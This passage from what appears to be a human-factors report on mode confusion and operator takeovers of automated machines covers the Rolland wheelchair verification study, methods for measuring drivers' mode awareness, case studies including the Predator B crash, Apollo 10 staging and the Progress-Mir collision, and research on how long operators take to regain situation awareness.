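The machine's behavior stops matching the user's mental model at the second input, but the user sees nothing wrong until the fourth. On the battery-changing arm, x could be lowering the gripper, y closing it and z lifting it. The operator would see the gripper close and the arm lift as usual, and would notice the problem only when the arm lifted a second time instead of going down.

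Perfect vigilance would not have helped, because the second and third outputs were exactly what the user expected. The example also shows why a surprised operator may look for the cause in the wrong place. The operator would naturally suspect the last command, which did not change the mode. An operator who takes over between the second and fourth inputs is at an even greater disadvantage, because they never saw the b.

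### The Rolland wheelchair

Bredereke and Lankenau tried out the definition on Rolland, a commercial powered wheelchair that their university had fitted with a computer, a ring of sonar sensors and a laser range finder. The user steers with a joystick. A safety module intercepts the joystick's commands before they reach the motors, passes harmless ones on unchanged and stops the chair if it is about to hit something. Other software can steer the chair around obstacles. Rolland is a good model of the problem in layered robots because software can alter a person's command before it reaches the wheels.

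The obstacle-avoidance software predicts the chair's path from the current joystick position and compares it with a map of nearby objects. If the path runs to the left of a doorpost, the software infers that the user wants to pass on the left and steers the chair smoothly round the post. If the user steers straight at an object, the software infers that they want to approach it and does not adjust the steering.

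This mode starts without the user asking for it, and the user may not notice. They would then hold the joystick still throughout the detour, and without a correction the chair would end up heading in the wrong direction. The software therefore steers back to the original heading after passing the obstacle. As long as the joystick has not moved, the software interprets it relative to the direction the chair faced when the detour began. A user can travel down a crowded corridor by pointing the joystick ahead, without having to notice the change of mode.

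Bredereke and Lankenau looked for remaining problems by describing the wheelchair and one user's mental model in CSP. The mental model had four parts: halted, under the user's control, avoiding an obstacle and steering back. They simplified both descriptions heavily, for instance by reducing speeds between −42 and 84 centimetres per second to "standstill", "slow" and "fast". The simplified descriptions came to about 1,400 lines, including comments. A program called FDR then checked whether the perceived wheelchair refined the mental model. One check explored about 100,000 states and 300,000 transitions. The unsimplified version was far too large to check.

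**The obstacle behind the user.** Bredereke and Lankenau found this problem before the automatic check, when they had to write down what the user can see. On a bend, the back of the chair swings outwards and may come close to something behind the user's head, so the software intervenes. In one sequence that FDR produced, the user steers right at full speed and sees an obstacle that is still a safe distance away. The chair suddenly stops because of a second, closer obstacle that the user can't see. The user thinks they are in control and can't explain the stop. Bredereke and Lankenau proposed a light that comes on whenever the software is avoiding an obstacle or steering back.

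Operators can lose track because their senses work at different speeds. The user feels the joystick move at once, but the sense of balance takes time to register that the chair is moving. FDR found a sequence in which the user pushes the joystick forward and then to the right before feeling any response to the first command. Bredereke and Lankenau did not consider this serious at the chair's speed of 6 kilometres per hour, and resolved it by assuming that the chair reacts slowly enough for the senses to keep up. That assumption would be much harder to defend for a remote robot whose pictures arrive seconds late, because an operator can send several commands before seeing the effect of the first.

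**Steering at a standstill.** The user can turn the wheels while the chair is stationary, but believed that they returned to straight ahead whenever it stopped and could not be turned until it moved off again. This matters for safety because a tight turn round a nearby obstacle may be possible only if the wheels are already at full lock when the chair starts. Bredereke and Lankenau fixed the problem by correcting the user's belief.

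After these repairs, FDR found no further mode confusion in any possible sequence of events. This is a complete proof about the two descriptions, but the repairs limit how far it applies to real wheelchair users. Bredereke and Lankenau handled the unseen obstacle by giving the modelled user accurate knowledge of what they could not see. The proof therefore applies to a well-informed user whose senses keep up with the chair.

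The main limit is that the only mental model came from Lankenau himself, who had driven the chair a great deal, had read its source code and could write down his expectations in CSP. The two researchers maintained that he did not think about the code while driving, but acknowledged that an expert's model would not reveal problems specific to beginners. They wanted to show that the method worked, and it did. Even Lankenau had a false belief about the chair's steering, and less experienced users are unlikely to have fewer false beliefs.

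Applying the method to other robots requires the mental models of ordinary operators, which are still hard to obtain, according to *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023). One proposal is to build a model from questionnaires and refine it until it is the smallest one that is still safe. But people learn and forget, and what they tell an interviewer may differ from what they act on. Bredereke and Lankenau's definition also assumes that the mental model stays the same. An operator who returns to a robot after a break has to reconstruct theirs, including which mode the robot is in, and can get the mode wrong even if they know how every mode works.

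### Four causes and five recommendations

Bredereke and Lankenau derived four causes of mode confusion from the definition, one for each way the perceived machine and the mental model can differ. Their five recommendations address these causes. The examples in the table apply them to the battery-changing arm.

| Cause | Example | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect knowledge of the system or its surroundings | The operator thinks that "resume" continues from where the arm stopped, but it repeats the grasp | Document the required behaviour explicitly and rigorously |
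| Incorrect simplification to what matters for safety | The operator thinks only about the gripper and disregards whether joint protection is on | Document the safety-relevant behaviour separately, or mark it clearly |
| Incorrect observation | The elbow is out of view, or the operator is too busy to take in a message | Check that the user can physically observe every safety-relevant event; check that the user will also become conscious of it |
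| Incorrect processing of a correct mental model | The operator knows that a failed grasp leads to another attempt, but forgets that one has just failed | Make the system deterministic, so that the user does not have to keep track of several possible outcomes |

The last recommendation is the hardest for an autonomous robot to meet. A robot is useful because it chooses its actions according to circumstances, and many of these choices look arbitrary to someone who cannot see what its sensors detect. Bredereke and Lankenau proposed that the machine signal each internal choice in a way the user can observe. This is feasible for a wheelchair with a handful of routines, but a layered robot may switch skills many times a minute, and an operator would probably stop paying attention if every switch produced a signal.

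Rachid Hourizi and Peter Johnson raised a different objection in 2001. They argued that the underlying problem lies in perception and knowledge, because people who believe a system is in one mode tend to notice whatever confirms that belief. Bredereke and Lankenau replied that their definition already covers this as a case in which the user's senses miss different things depending on the mode. They are correct, but their reply doesn't help an engineer much, because they admitted that such biased perception would be difficult to describe precisely enough to check.

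### Finding out which mode a person has in mind

To measure how often operators confuse modes, an experimenter has to find out which mode they believe the robot is in. Much of the recent work on this problem concerns cars, because a single car may now offer several levels of automation with different duties for the driver. These researchers distinguish knowing which modes exist and how they work (type 1 awareness) from knowing which one is active (type 2).

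Experimenters often conclude that a driver knew which mode was active because the driver did what that mode requires. In *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, Plum and Shi (2025) showed why this inference is unreliable. They described a driver who answers a text message while using a system that requires constant attention to the road. The driver may think the car is in a mode that permits texting, or may know that it isn't and text anyway. A driver who is wrong about the mode may also do the right thing by luck or because the display prompted it.

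The same ambiguity arises with the stopped arm. If an operator presses "resume" and the gripper hits a loose bolt, they may have thought the arm was in a different mode, or they may have known the mode and taken a chance. Even if nothing goes wrong, the operator may not have known what was in control. Plum and Shi knew of no standard way to measure awareness of driving modes and recommended combining several methods to rule out other explanations.

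Van der Ploeg and colleagues reached the same conclusion after comparing the available methods. Questionnaires are easy to use on a large scale, but drivers may misread the questions. Slow reactions can also come from tiredness or inattention. Eye-tracking and heart-rate measurements need equipment that may change how people behave. A secondary task can show that a driver is overloaded, but not that they have mistaken the mode.

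The TNO team also drove a BMW on German motorways to look for situations that could cause mode confusion. In one, the car had just started driving itself in slow traffic when the vehicles ahead sped up, and the car prompted the driver to take over. The driver pressed the accelerator to the floor and nothing happened. He was touching the steering wheel without gripping it, and in this mode the car does not respond to the accelerator unless it detects a firm grip. UN rules for such systems contain the same condition. Other drivers in the tests took over without difficulty when they had no urgent need to accelerate.

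This is one incident with one driver, but it shows how hard classification can be. The driver knew he was supposed to take control and may have believed he already had. A recording of the car's speed would show only a late takeover, which an analyst could easily attribute to distraction. Explaining the delay required both his remark at the time that he couldn't press the throttle and a check of the manual.

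De Goede, Cleij and colleagues (2025), at the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, tested another method of measuring mode confusion for the same ministry. According to the TNO team, they paused a virtual-reality driving simulation and asked participants which mode the car was in, with promising results. SAGAT uses the same freeze technique. Sarter and Woods objected in 1993 that its questions give hints, so the answers show what people can recall when prompted, but not what they would have thought of unprompted. Their own study supports the objection, since some pilots who had mishandled the automatic throttle could describe it correctly as soon as they were asked.

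They preferred to include events in the scenario that an aware operator should visibly respond to, and then interview the operator about why they did or did not respond. For the arm, an experimenter could switch the software to a different mode without saying so and ask the operator to move the gripper. An operator who noticed the change would first switch the arm back to manual. The interview is needed because an operator might also do that out of habit, like the pilot who got the aborted takeoff right by following the procedure.

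Better measurement may reveal problems that a clearer display would not solve. In *Mind over Matter*, 16 people travelled on a public motorway in a car that simulated two levels of automation, with two interfaces. Mode confusion occurred with both interfaces, and the researchers concluded that the drivers' preconceptions about the automation contributed substantially to it. With so few participants, the study could not rule out a moderate difference between the interfaces.

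There is much less evidence from robotics. *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation* (Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 103 publications, of which 16 were about human-robot interaction. Most of the studies took place in simulators or laboratories. Robot designers did not agree on what to call the modes, and their displays used labels such as "inspection", "supervised", "supervisory" and "autonomous". An operator who moves from one robot to another could reasonably take "supervised" and "supervisory" to mean the same thing, and could not tell from the label whether the joystick was controlling the robot.

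## What do failed takeovers in space and remote operations show?

Experiments on robot operators are scarce, but investigators have reconstructed several real events in which an operator misjudged a machine. Three happened during takeovers of a lunar module in 1969, a cargo spacecraft in 1997 and a border-patrol drone in 2006. In a fourth, in January 2026, a remote worker gave a driverless car the wrong answer to a question. In the three takeovers, the trouble was mostly that a fact was missing from the displays or hard to pick out when the operator needed it. None of the official accounts of these four events describes an operator whose attention had faded after hours of idle watching.

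### The Predator B crash near Nogales

On the night of 25 April 2006, a Predator B unmanned aircraft was patrolling the Mexican border for US Customs and Border Protection. The manufacturer, General Atomics, supplied the pilot, who sat in a ground control station in Sierra Vista, Arizona. The pilot flew the aircraft from one of the station's two nearly identical consoles, and a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the other.

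Each console had a "condition lever" whose function depended on what the console was controlling. The table is based on the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the border agency.

| Lever position | Console flying the aircraft | Console operating the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
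| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Closes the iris |

Camera operators normally left the second console's lever in the middle. If flight control switched to that console with the lever still there, the engine would stop.

The second console also served as a backup, which the crew needed because the screens sometimes froze. According to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), a log in the station listed 16 of these lockups since the previous December, including two just before this flight. A technician swapped the main processor cards between the consoles, everything then seemed to work, and the aircraft took off.

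The pilot took control at 3 a.m. for his second spell of the night, after what he described as a normal briefing. About half an hour later his lower screen went blank. When it came back, the data from the aircraft had frozen, so he decided to move to the second console. The agent sitting there got up and left the station.

The checklist for this switch had five items and called for a pilot in each seat. The first two items were to check that the stability system was on and the ignition was "hot". The third was to match the setting that stops the engine. The pilot told investigators that he was in a hurry and did not use the checklist. He checked the stability system and the ignition but left the lever in the middle.

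The recorded data show what followed.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:32:57 | Control passes to the second console |
| 03:32:58 | The lever is in the stop position |
| 03:33:01 | An engine-out warning appears on the lower display |
| 03:33:15 | The camera picture disappears |
| 03:34:11 | The aircraft enters a left turn |
| 03:35:03 | All remaining data and video stop |

The console displayed the correct diagnosis four seconds after the switch, but the warning was on a crowded display that also highlighted several other problems and did not rank them by urgency. A pilot would usually also see the engine readings turn red on the upper display, but this console's upper display showed no flight data because a camera operator does not need it. An alarm sounded, but the station used the same tone for every fault. The technician heard it and thought the satellite link had dropped.

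The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height and did not know why. The technician recalled him saying that the second console had also locked up, but it had not. They decided to trigger the aircraft's lost-link routine, a stored route it follows when it loses contact with the ground, so the technician switched off the ground transmitter. That may be why the data stopped at 03:35:03, though the brief does not give the time of the switch-off.

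This would have been a reasonable response to two frozen consoles. The routine was supposed to make the aircraft climb to 15,000 feet and circle until the crew regained contact. With its engine off, the aircraft kept sinking. It was running on battery power and had shut down its satellite link to save electricity, which prevented the automatic ignition from working.

An instructor came over from another building, looked at the console and pointed out that the controls were in the wrong positions. By then the aircraft had dropped below the line of sight and the radio could not reach it. It hit a hillside at about 03:50, within 100 yards of a house, and injured nobody. The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly recognised that it had stopped.

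The board gave two probable causes. The pilot did not use the checklist, which led to the closed fuel valve and the loss of power, and no flight instructor was in the control station, although the border agency had approved this pilot only on condition that one was present. The board also listed three contributing factors: repeated lockups that nobody had resolved, the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance procedures, and the agency's inadequate oversight of the programme.

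Of the 17 recommendations to the agency, these bear most directly on the takeover:

- Modify the system so that nobody can shut the engine down inadvertently.
- Give safety-critical faults, including lockups, adequate visual and audible warnings, in order of urgency.
- Find and correct the causes of the lockups.
- Train pilots until they are proficient in emergency procedures, and teach them what the aircraft does after losing its link.
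- Keep a backup pilot, or someone who provides equivalent safety, readily available.

Carrigan, Long and colleagues classify the event as mode confusion in *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*. The lever fits Donald Norman's account of what causes mode errors, but it is less clear that the pilot had lost track of anything. He had 519 hours on the older Predator A, whose console has no such lever, and only 27 on the Predator B. His training record showed five uncompleted events, including handover procedures in the air. He may have forgotten about the lever in his hurry, or never properly learned that it mattered.

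### Apollo 10 at staging

In May 1969, Apollo 10 rehearsed the first Moon landing without touching down. Thomas Stafford and Eugene Cernan took the lunar module to within 47,400 feet of the surface. Before returning to the command module, they had to drop the lunar module's lower half, a step called staging.

They chose to do this under the abort guidance system, the backup to the main guidance system. Setting one of its switches to attitude hold kept the spacecraft pointing in the same direction, while setting it to automatic turned the spacecraft to point at the command module. A separate group of switches determined whether the thrusters responded to the system's commands.

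NASA's *Apollo 10 Mission Report* (1969) reconstructs the sequence from telemetry. About four minutes before staging, the crew verified that the mode switch was in attitude hold. They put the thrusters under that switch's control 51 seconds before staging, although the flight plan scheduled this for two minutes before. Five seconds later the mode changed to automatic, stayed there for three seconds and changed back, and the spacecraft moved in all three axes. After about 40 more seconds the mode changed to automatic again. The spacecraft began to swing towards the command module, and the crew dropped the lower half four seconds later.

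The motion then became much more violent, with the spacecraft pitching at 19 degrees per second and rolling and yawing at more than 25. The crew tried to stop it by hand, but the automatic commands overpowered the hand controller. Telemetry shows the main guidance system's mode switch moving to automatic seven seconds after staging, although the backup system was apparently still steering. The spacecraft settled only when it was pointing at the command module, where the automatic mode was designed to point it. The crew had put the switches back by about 24 seconds after staging.

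The crew had seen the spacecraft turn through the window and on their instruments, and a warning light had indicated that the guidance platform might have lost its reference. A quick inspection showed that it had not. The next engine firing was still almost ten minutes away, so they had time to prepare, and they completed the rendezvous normally.

A faulty gyro made the motion harder to interpret because it falsely indicated a slow yaw of 1.7 degrees per second. The crew suspected the gyro when the spacecraft began to "wallow" shortly before staging, and they confirmed the fault with the hand controller. But NASA concluded that someone moved the mode switch to automatic while the crew were diagnosing the gyro and reacting to it. The crew did not know that the switch change was also causing odd motion.

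The evidence for the moved switch is strong but indirect. Engineers found that an electrical explanation would have required four particular kinds of damage within the same four inches of wiring. The pilots' account in the same mission report describes the suspected gyro and the sudden roll but doesn't mention a change to automatic. NASA did not identify who moved the switch, or what that person thought it would do.

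This is the clearest example of mode confusion among the three takeovers. The crew had checked the mode minutes earlier and had good reason to expect attitude hold, but the vehicle behaved as it would in the automatic mode. Like the airline pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator, they made the mistake while busy flying.

### The Progress collision with Mir

Progress cargo ships normally used a radar system called Kurs to dock with the Russian space station Mir. Kurs came from Ukraine and became expensive and hard to obtain after the Soviet Union broke up, so Russia wanted to know whether a cosmonaut could bring a ship in from several kilometres away using Toru, the manual backup. The operator sat inside Mir with two hand controllers and watched television pictures from a camera on the approaching ship.

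A first attempt in March 1997 nearly ended in a collision. The commander, Vasili Tsibliyev, got no picture on his monitor and had to steer the ship clear using what the crew could see through the windows. *Collision in Space*, an analysis from NASA's Ames Research Center, suggests interference from the Kurs radar as one possible explanation for the missing picture. Flight controllers had the radar switched off for the second attempt, on 25 June. This time Tsibliyev had a picture, but no measurements of distance or speed.

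He took control at a range of about 6 kilometres, when the ship was already closing at an estimated 6.5 metres per second instead of the planned 5. With constant braking, stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a ship moving 30% too fast needs about 69% more room to stop.

Under the procedure, he was to brake when Mir's image reached certain sizes against a grid on the screen. The size of the image indicated distance, but he could judge speed only from how quickly the image grew. The Ames analysis estimates that a person can at best detect speed changes of about 5% this way, and his conditions were much worse than ideal because the picture had low contrast and the camera looked down at Mir against moving clouds. Each time he turned the ship to keep Mir in view, the picture shifted much as it would if the ship were drifting sideways. The crew could not measure the ship's distance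 with a hand-held laser because they could not see it through a window at the right times.

According to the Ames account, Tsibliyev had been steering for about a quarter of an hour when he realised the ship was coming in too fast. By then it was some 250 metres away and about a minute from impact. He braked continuously, but it struck the Spektr module at about 3 metres per second. According to NASA's status report that day, he told ground controllers that it had come in very fast and that he couldn't stop it. The collision punctured the hull, and the crew sealed off the damaged module in 11 minutes, within the roughly 28 minutes they had before they would have had to abandon the station.

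RSC Energia, the company responsible for Mir, mainly blamed the commander, Tsibliyev. Its representative, Valery Ryumin, told a NASA review that Tsibliyev had broken procedure by braking late and failing to cancel the ship's sideways motion (*Valery Ryumin's Comments at the STS-86 FRR*, 1997). At 400 metres the ship was moving too fast both forward and sideways, and he chose to continue the approach.

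This version implies that he knew about the excess speed at 400 metres, while according to the Ames analysis he discovered it at 250. The two points are perhaps only half a minute of flight apart, but the difference determines whether he knowingly took a risk. Telemetry can show how fast the ship was going at 400 metres, but not how fast he thought it was going. Energia also had recordings of the crew's conversations that might settle this, but Ryumin did not cite them on this point. Energia had an interest in the answer, because it had defended the decision to run the test. Ryumin did concede that the flight engineer should have taken part, and that the crew had not used all the instruments available for monitoring the approach independently.

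The collision seems to have happened mainly because Tsibliyev lacked information. He was steering the ship and watching its picture closely, so he was in the loop in the ordinary sense. Closer attention would have helped only slightly, because the screen did not show speed. Radar readings would probably have revealed the problem several minutes earlier.

Two features do resemble an out-of-the-loop failure. He took over a ship that was already going too fast, and he had last practised on the Toru simulator four months before, because Mir had none on board. Fatigue may also have contributed, as he had had only two days of rest in those four months. After the collision, some cosmonauts who tried a similar approach in a simulator also missed the docking port or hit the station. Their failures do not necessarily clear him of blame, because many of those trials gave the simulated ship a badly displaced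 centre of mass, which probably made it harder to control than the real one.

### A wrong answer in Austin

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a more recent case, involving a remote worker who never took the controls. On the morning of 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out.

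The car's software sent a question to a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No". The car drove on past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. There was no crash.

The software drove the car throughout. The agent supplied one fact, which was enough to release a car that had been waiting safely. A supervisor can therefore cause the wrong movement without selecting a mode or touching a joystick. The danger came from answering wrongly. Because the car had already stopped, taking longer to answer would probably have done no harm.

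The NTSB's March 2026 account is preliminary and gives no probable cause. It does not describe the agent's screen, how clear or current the picture was, or how long the agent took to reply. Four other vehicles had driven past the bus before the agent replied, and an agent who saw them might have concluded that the bus's signals were off. The agent may also have misread the question or selected the wrong answer.

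### Separating the causes

All three takeovers could be described as a "loss of situation awareness", but the phrase doesn't explain why they failed, as Dekker's criticism of it would suggest. The table shows what went wrong in each event.

| Event | What the operator misjudged | Controls and displays | Training | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator B | Whether the engine was running | One lever with two functions; a buried warning | No record of practice at switching consoles | Repeated lockups |
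| Apollo 10 | Which mode was steering | Similar mode switches for two guidance systems | No failure identified | False gyro reading |
| Progress | Closing speed | No reading of range or speed | Four months since simulator practice | Radar deliberately off |
| Waymo car | Possibly whether the bus's signals were on | Not described | Not described | No fault established |

Carrigan and colleagues attribute the Predator crash not only to the console but also to unclear arrangements for approving pilots, the lack of a simulator and a design that made automatic ignition depend on a satellite link. They also argue that the system should block a transfer while the levers are in different positions, because designers should expect operators to make mistakes. Engineers proposed such a change after the crash, but the NTSB could not assess it because the agency and General Atomics had not released the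 details.

The records are most reliable on physical mechanisms. They show that the lever was in the middle position, which closes the fuel valve, and that the engine stopped. They are much weaker evidence of how far training or fatigue contributed, because nobody can repeat the flight with a better-trained pilot. The NTSB treated the instructor's absence as a cause, and Carrigan and colleagues found this reasonable because he spotted the misplaced controls almost at once. But he arrived after the pilot had explained the trouble, and he had not just been through a lockup. He might have been slower if he had been in the station from the start.

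Accident files also leave out the takeovers that went well. Most of the 16 logged lockups did not destroy an aircraft, but the log doesn't show how many happened in flight or how many led a pilot to change consoles. That makes it impossible to calculate from the log how often a hurried pilot forgets the lever. The four cases with unusually good records also can't show that missing information causes more failed takeovers than fading attention does, because lapses in attention usually leave no trace in the data, unlike a lever position.

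A roughly comparable incident occurred earlier, in July 2004, when the US Coast Guard was flying an Altair, a General Atomics aircraft very similar to the Predator B. Its engine stopped after the crew switched operating positions and cut off the fuel. That two crews made the same mistake suggests that the layout made it an easy one to make, whatever the Nogales pilot's shortcomings. The Coast Guard crew restarted their engine, but the NTSB mentions the incident only in a footnote, which does not explain how they realized the engine had stopped.

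## How long does it take to regain awareness?

Whether a takeover succeeds depends on how much time the operator has and how much they must find out before acting. The pilot near Nogales had about 17 minutes between stopping the aircraft's engine and the crash. Tsibliyev had about a minute between noticing the cargo ship's speed and the collision.

### Touching the controls, understanding and steering steadily

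Operators can reach for the controls long before they understand the situation. Most research that times these two steps separately has been done in cars, where a driver who has been reading may have only seconds to respond to a takeover request. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) collects several such times from driving simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on takeovers. *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues) summarises newer tests on real roads.

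| What the driver has done | Time after the request | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Looked away from the other task | 0.5 s on average | Lu and colleagues |
| Put their hands on the wheel | 1.5 s on average | Lu and colleagues |
| Steered or braked deliberately | 2.7 s on average | Liang and colleagues |
| Scanned the mirrors | About 3 s on average | Lu and colleagues |
| Gone back to watching the road as in manual driving | At least 15 s | Bazilinskyy and colleagues |
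| Fully stabilised the car | Up to 20 or 40 s | Lu and colleagues |

These figures come from different experiments, so the gaps between them are approximate. Still, drivers first steer or brake deliberately at about the same time as they scan their mirrors, so many probably act before they know what is around them.

"Takeover time" can refer to more than one row of the table. Some researchers measure it until the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. Liang and colleagues measure it until the first conscious input, which usually means turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake more than 10% of the way. The average of 2.7 seconds comes from an earlier analysis of 520 takeover cases, in which study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

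Takeover time is also a poor guide to awareness. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers with better awareness looked back at the road and switched modes sooner. But once the researchers controlled for another factor, awareness explained little about when drivers made their first conscious input. An operator who takes the joystick quickly may therefore understand the situation no better than a slower one.

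### The condition for a safe takeover

A takeover is in time if its stages together take less than the time budget:

noticing + orienting + deciding + acting < time budget

Stabilising, the fifth stage, also belongs on the left if the operator must have steady control of the robot by the deadline, for example to guide an arm between two pipes. If a single press of a stop button removes the danger, the operator can achieve steady control after the deadline.

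In this example with invented numbers, a robot arm is moving at 5 centimetres per second towards an obstacle 40 centimetres away when it signals for help. The time budget is 40/5 = 8 seconds. The operator takes 2 seconds to notice the signal, 5 to orient, 2 to decide and 2 to act, for a total of 11 seconds. The arm hits the obstacle 3 seconds before the operator's command takes effect.

Halving the orienting time would still leave a total of 8.5 seconds, which is too long for this arm. The designer could have the arm signal from more than 55 centimetres away, or slow it to less than about 3.6 centimetres per second. If the arm stopped before it signalled for help, the operator would not have this deadline.

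The condition has to hold for slow operators as well as average ones. Liang and colleagues note that takeover times typically have a long upper tail, so a time budget based on the average is too short for many people. In one experiment they tabulate, young drivers without a phone took an average of 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. The standard deviation in dense traffic was 1.17 seconds, so a driver two standard deviations slower than average would need about 5.9 seconds.

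People also adjust to the time they have. In a simulator experiment that both reviews describe, drivers who had 5 seconds before a collision took over in 2.10 seconds on average, and those who had 7 seconds took 2.89. The drivers with less time braked and steered more abruptly. If engineers base the time budget on takeovers measured under a tight deadline, they will give operators only enough time for a rushed response.

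Liang and colleagues therefore divide the time budget into the takeover time and a buffer for what comes afterwards. They subtracted the takeover times from the budgets recommended in ten studies. The takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer 6.00 seconds, so the drivers had most of the budget left when they first steered or braked. A driver who gets a request very early may see nothing wrong and dismiss it as a false alarm, so more time is not always better.

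### When the autopilot lets go

Marquez and Ramirez's pilots could diagnose failures during an automatic lunar landing, but they did not have to take over halfway down. In an MIT thesis, Hainley (2011) studied the switch from autopilot to manual control. Thirteen people with flight-simulator experience each flew 24 simulated approaches to the Moon. Each approach began on autopilot and then switched to one of three manual modes. In the simplest, the pilot controlled only pitch. In the second, the pilot also controlled roll and yaw, while the computer managed the rate of descent. In the third, the pilot also adjusted the rate of descent in steps.

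In half of the approaches, the landing point moved at the moment of the switch, so the pilot also had to steer towards a new target.

Hainley tracked the pilots' mental workload through their own ratings and their response times on a simple side task, where a slower response meant that flying left less attention to spare. The pilots also called out their altitude, fuel and location as they descended. The accuracy of these callouts gave a running measure of awareness, so Hainley did not have to freeze the simulator, which SAGAT requires.

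After the autopilot disengaged, the pilots responded significantly more slowly to the side task and their callouts became significantly less accurate. All the pilots ranked their workload as lowest before the switch and highest during it. *Pilot Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness During Lunar Landing Mode Transitions* (2013), the journal article on the experiment, reports that workload rose and callout accuracy fell in proportion to the number of axes the pilot had to control.

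Hainley also measured how far the lander's pitch strayed from the guidance. The error was larger when the landing point had moved (p = 0.0005), partly because moving the target itself creates an error for the pilot to remove. The error grew with the difficulty of the manual mode when the landing point had not moved (p = 0.025), but the mode made no consistent difference when the point had moved, perhaps because the new target had a larger effect.

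Taking control can lower a person's awareness. These pilots had been following the descent closely enough to call it out, but their awareness fell when they took the controls because flying used up their attention. An operator who has not been following the robot also has to catch up on the situation while controlling it takes up attention.

The callouts were the pilots' third priority, so some of the decline may have occurred because they knew the fuel level but were too busy to report it properly. The simulated lander was also heavy and slow to respond, which made a smooth switch particularly hard. The switch might be easier with a light robot arm.

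The experiment is better evidence that awareness dips than of how long the dip lasts. *Pilot-in-the-Loop Technology for Moon Landings* (French, McGrath and Rupert) takes its estimate of the duration from formation flying in high-performance aircraft, where pilots do not have full awareness until about 20 seconds after a manoeuvre. This is only a rough guide, because a lunar lander flies very differently.

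### A model of where the pilot looks

*A Closed-Loop Model of Operator Visual Attention, Situation Awareness, and Performance* (Johnson, Duda and colleagues, 2017) describes a computer model of attention during a switch from autopilot to manual flight. The simulated pilot keeps an estimate of every quantity that matters, such as pitch, altitude and fuel. Each estimate becomes more certain when the pilot looks at the relevant instrument and less certain while the pilot looks elsewhere.

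In the model, the instrument the pilot looks at next depends on the same four influences on gaze that Zhou and colleagues used, and on the pilot's uncertainty about the reading, which Johnson and colleagues added. Another part of the model turns the estimates into stick movements.

In Johnson and colleagues' model of a lunar lander pilot, the simulated pilot has to check the attitude display more often to keep the lander steady after the autopilot disengages. The pilot therefore checks low-priority readings less often and becomes less certain of them. They define this growth in uncertainty as a loss of situation awareness. They compared the model with data from a simulated lunar landing experiment and found that the share of attention it assigned to each instrument differed from the real pilots' by 3.6% or less on average.

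The definition is useful in practice because a designer can ask which reading will become outdated first during a takeover and quantify this before anyone makes a mistake.

However, the definition does not account for people who are certain but wrong, as the Apollo 10 crew may have been about their mode. An operator who is sure that an empty gripper is holding the battery would count as well aware, because their uncertainty is low.

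### Taking over a bolting robot

*Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (Pagliara, Petrone et al., 2025) timed takeovers of a real robot arm. The arm tightens a bolt on a clamp that joins two pipes, a job that scientific facilities with radiation hazards would like to do remotely. The test simulated a failure of the motor that turns the bolt, so the operator had to tighten the bolt by moving the whole arm.

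The operator steered the arm with a haptic device, a hand-held stylus that pushes back when the arm meets resistance. The arm's joints could not turn far enough to tighten the bolt in one movement, so the operator fitted the socket over the bolt, turned it part of the way, backed off and repeated the process. While doing this, the operator watched a camera view and a live torque reading.

Over 20 trials, the operator took 3 to 10 seconds to go from stopping the robot to controlling it effectively with the stylus. The operator spent some of that time lining up the stylus with the socket, and Pagliara and colleagues say that automatic alignment would make the changeover faster.

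This measures how long it takes to take hold of the controls. The clock started after the operator had noticed the fault, decided what to do and stopped the arm. The operator was also experienced, had trained on the device and knew what was going to fail. Someone answering an unexpected alarm would also need time for those earlier steps.

Nineteen of the 20 trials succeeded. In the other, the arm collided with itself and the operator did not realise it. The screen showed the arm's full posture, but the operator was presumably concentrating on the bolt. The crew at Cali had a similar gap in awareness.

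It is hard to generalise from that single failure because all the trials involved the same person on the same day. Even for that person, one failure in 20 trials is statistically compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 25%.

The changeover may be a small part of the total delay. Pagliara and colleagues cite a study of remote bolting at JET, a fusion reactor, where operators with different levels of experience typically needed 163 to 240 seconds per bolt. Individual problems, mostly due to small misalignments, caused delays of 12 seconds to more than 10 minutes. A few seconds spent lining up a stylus hardly matter by comparison, unless the arm is still moving.

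### What drivers and remote operators add

Lu and colleagues measured how long people take to understand a traffic scene, whereas none of these robotics or spaceflight experiments timed understanding separately. Their 34 participants, aged 20 to 31, watched animated clips of a three-lane road, seen from a car in the middle lane with four or six other cars nearby. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each one, participants placed the other cars on a map and indicated whether each was going faster or slower than their own.

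Participants placed the cars more accurately after longer clips, until the improvement levelled off at 7 to 12 seconds. Their judgement of speed was still improving at 20 seconds, the longest clip. They also glanced at the mirrors less often as time went on, which suggests they first worked out the general layout and then followed individual cars.

Judging relative speed from a moving picture is the slow part of regaining awareness, and Tsibliyev had to do it with the cargo ship. A robot's operator could read the speed at a glance if the screen displayed it.

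People may feel ready too early. In a pilot study for this experiment, seven people pressed a key when they thought they had seen enough to take over safely. They generally considered 12 seconds sufficient, but the shortest time was 3 seconds, well before placement accuracy levelled off in the main experiment. Pressing a "ready" button would therefore be weak evidence that an operator is ready.

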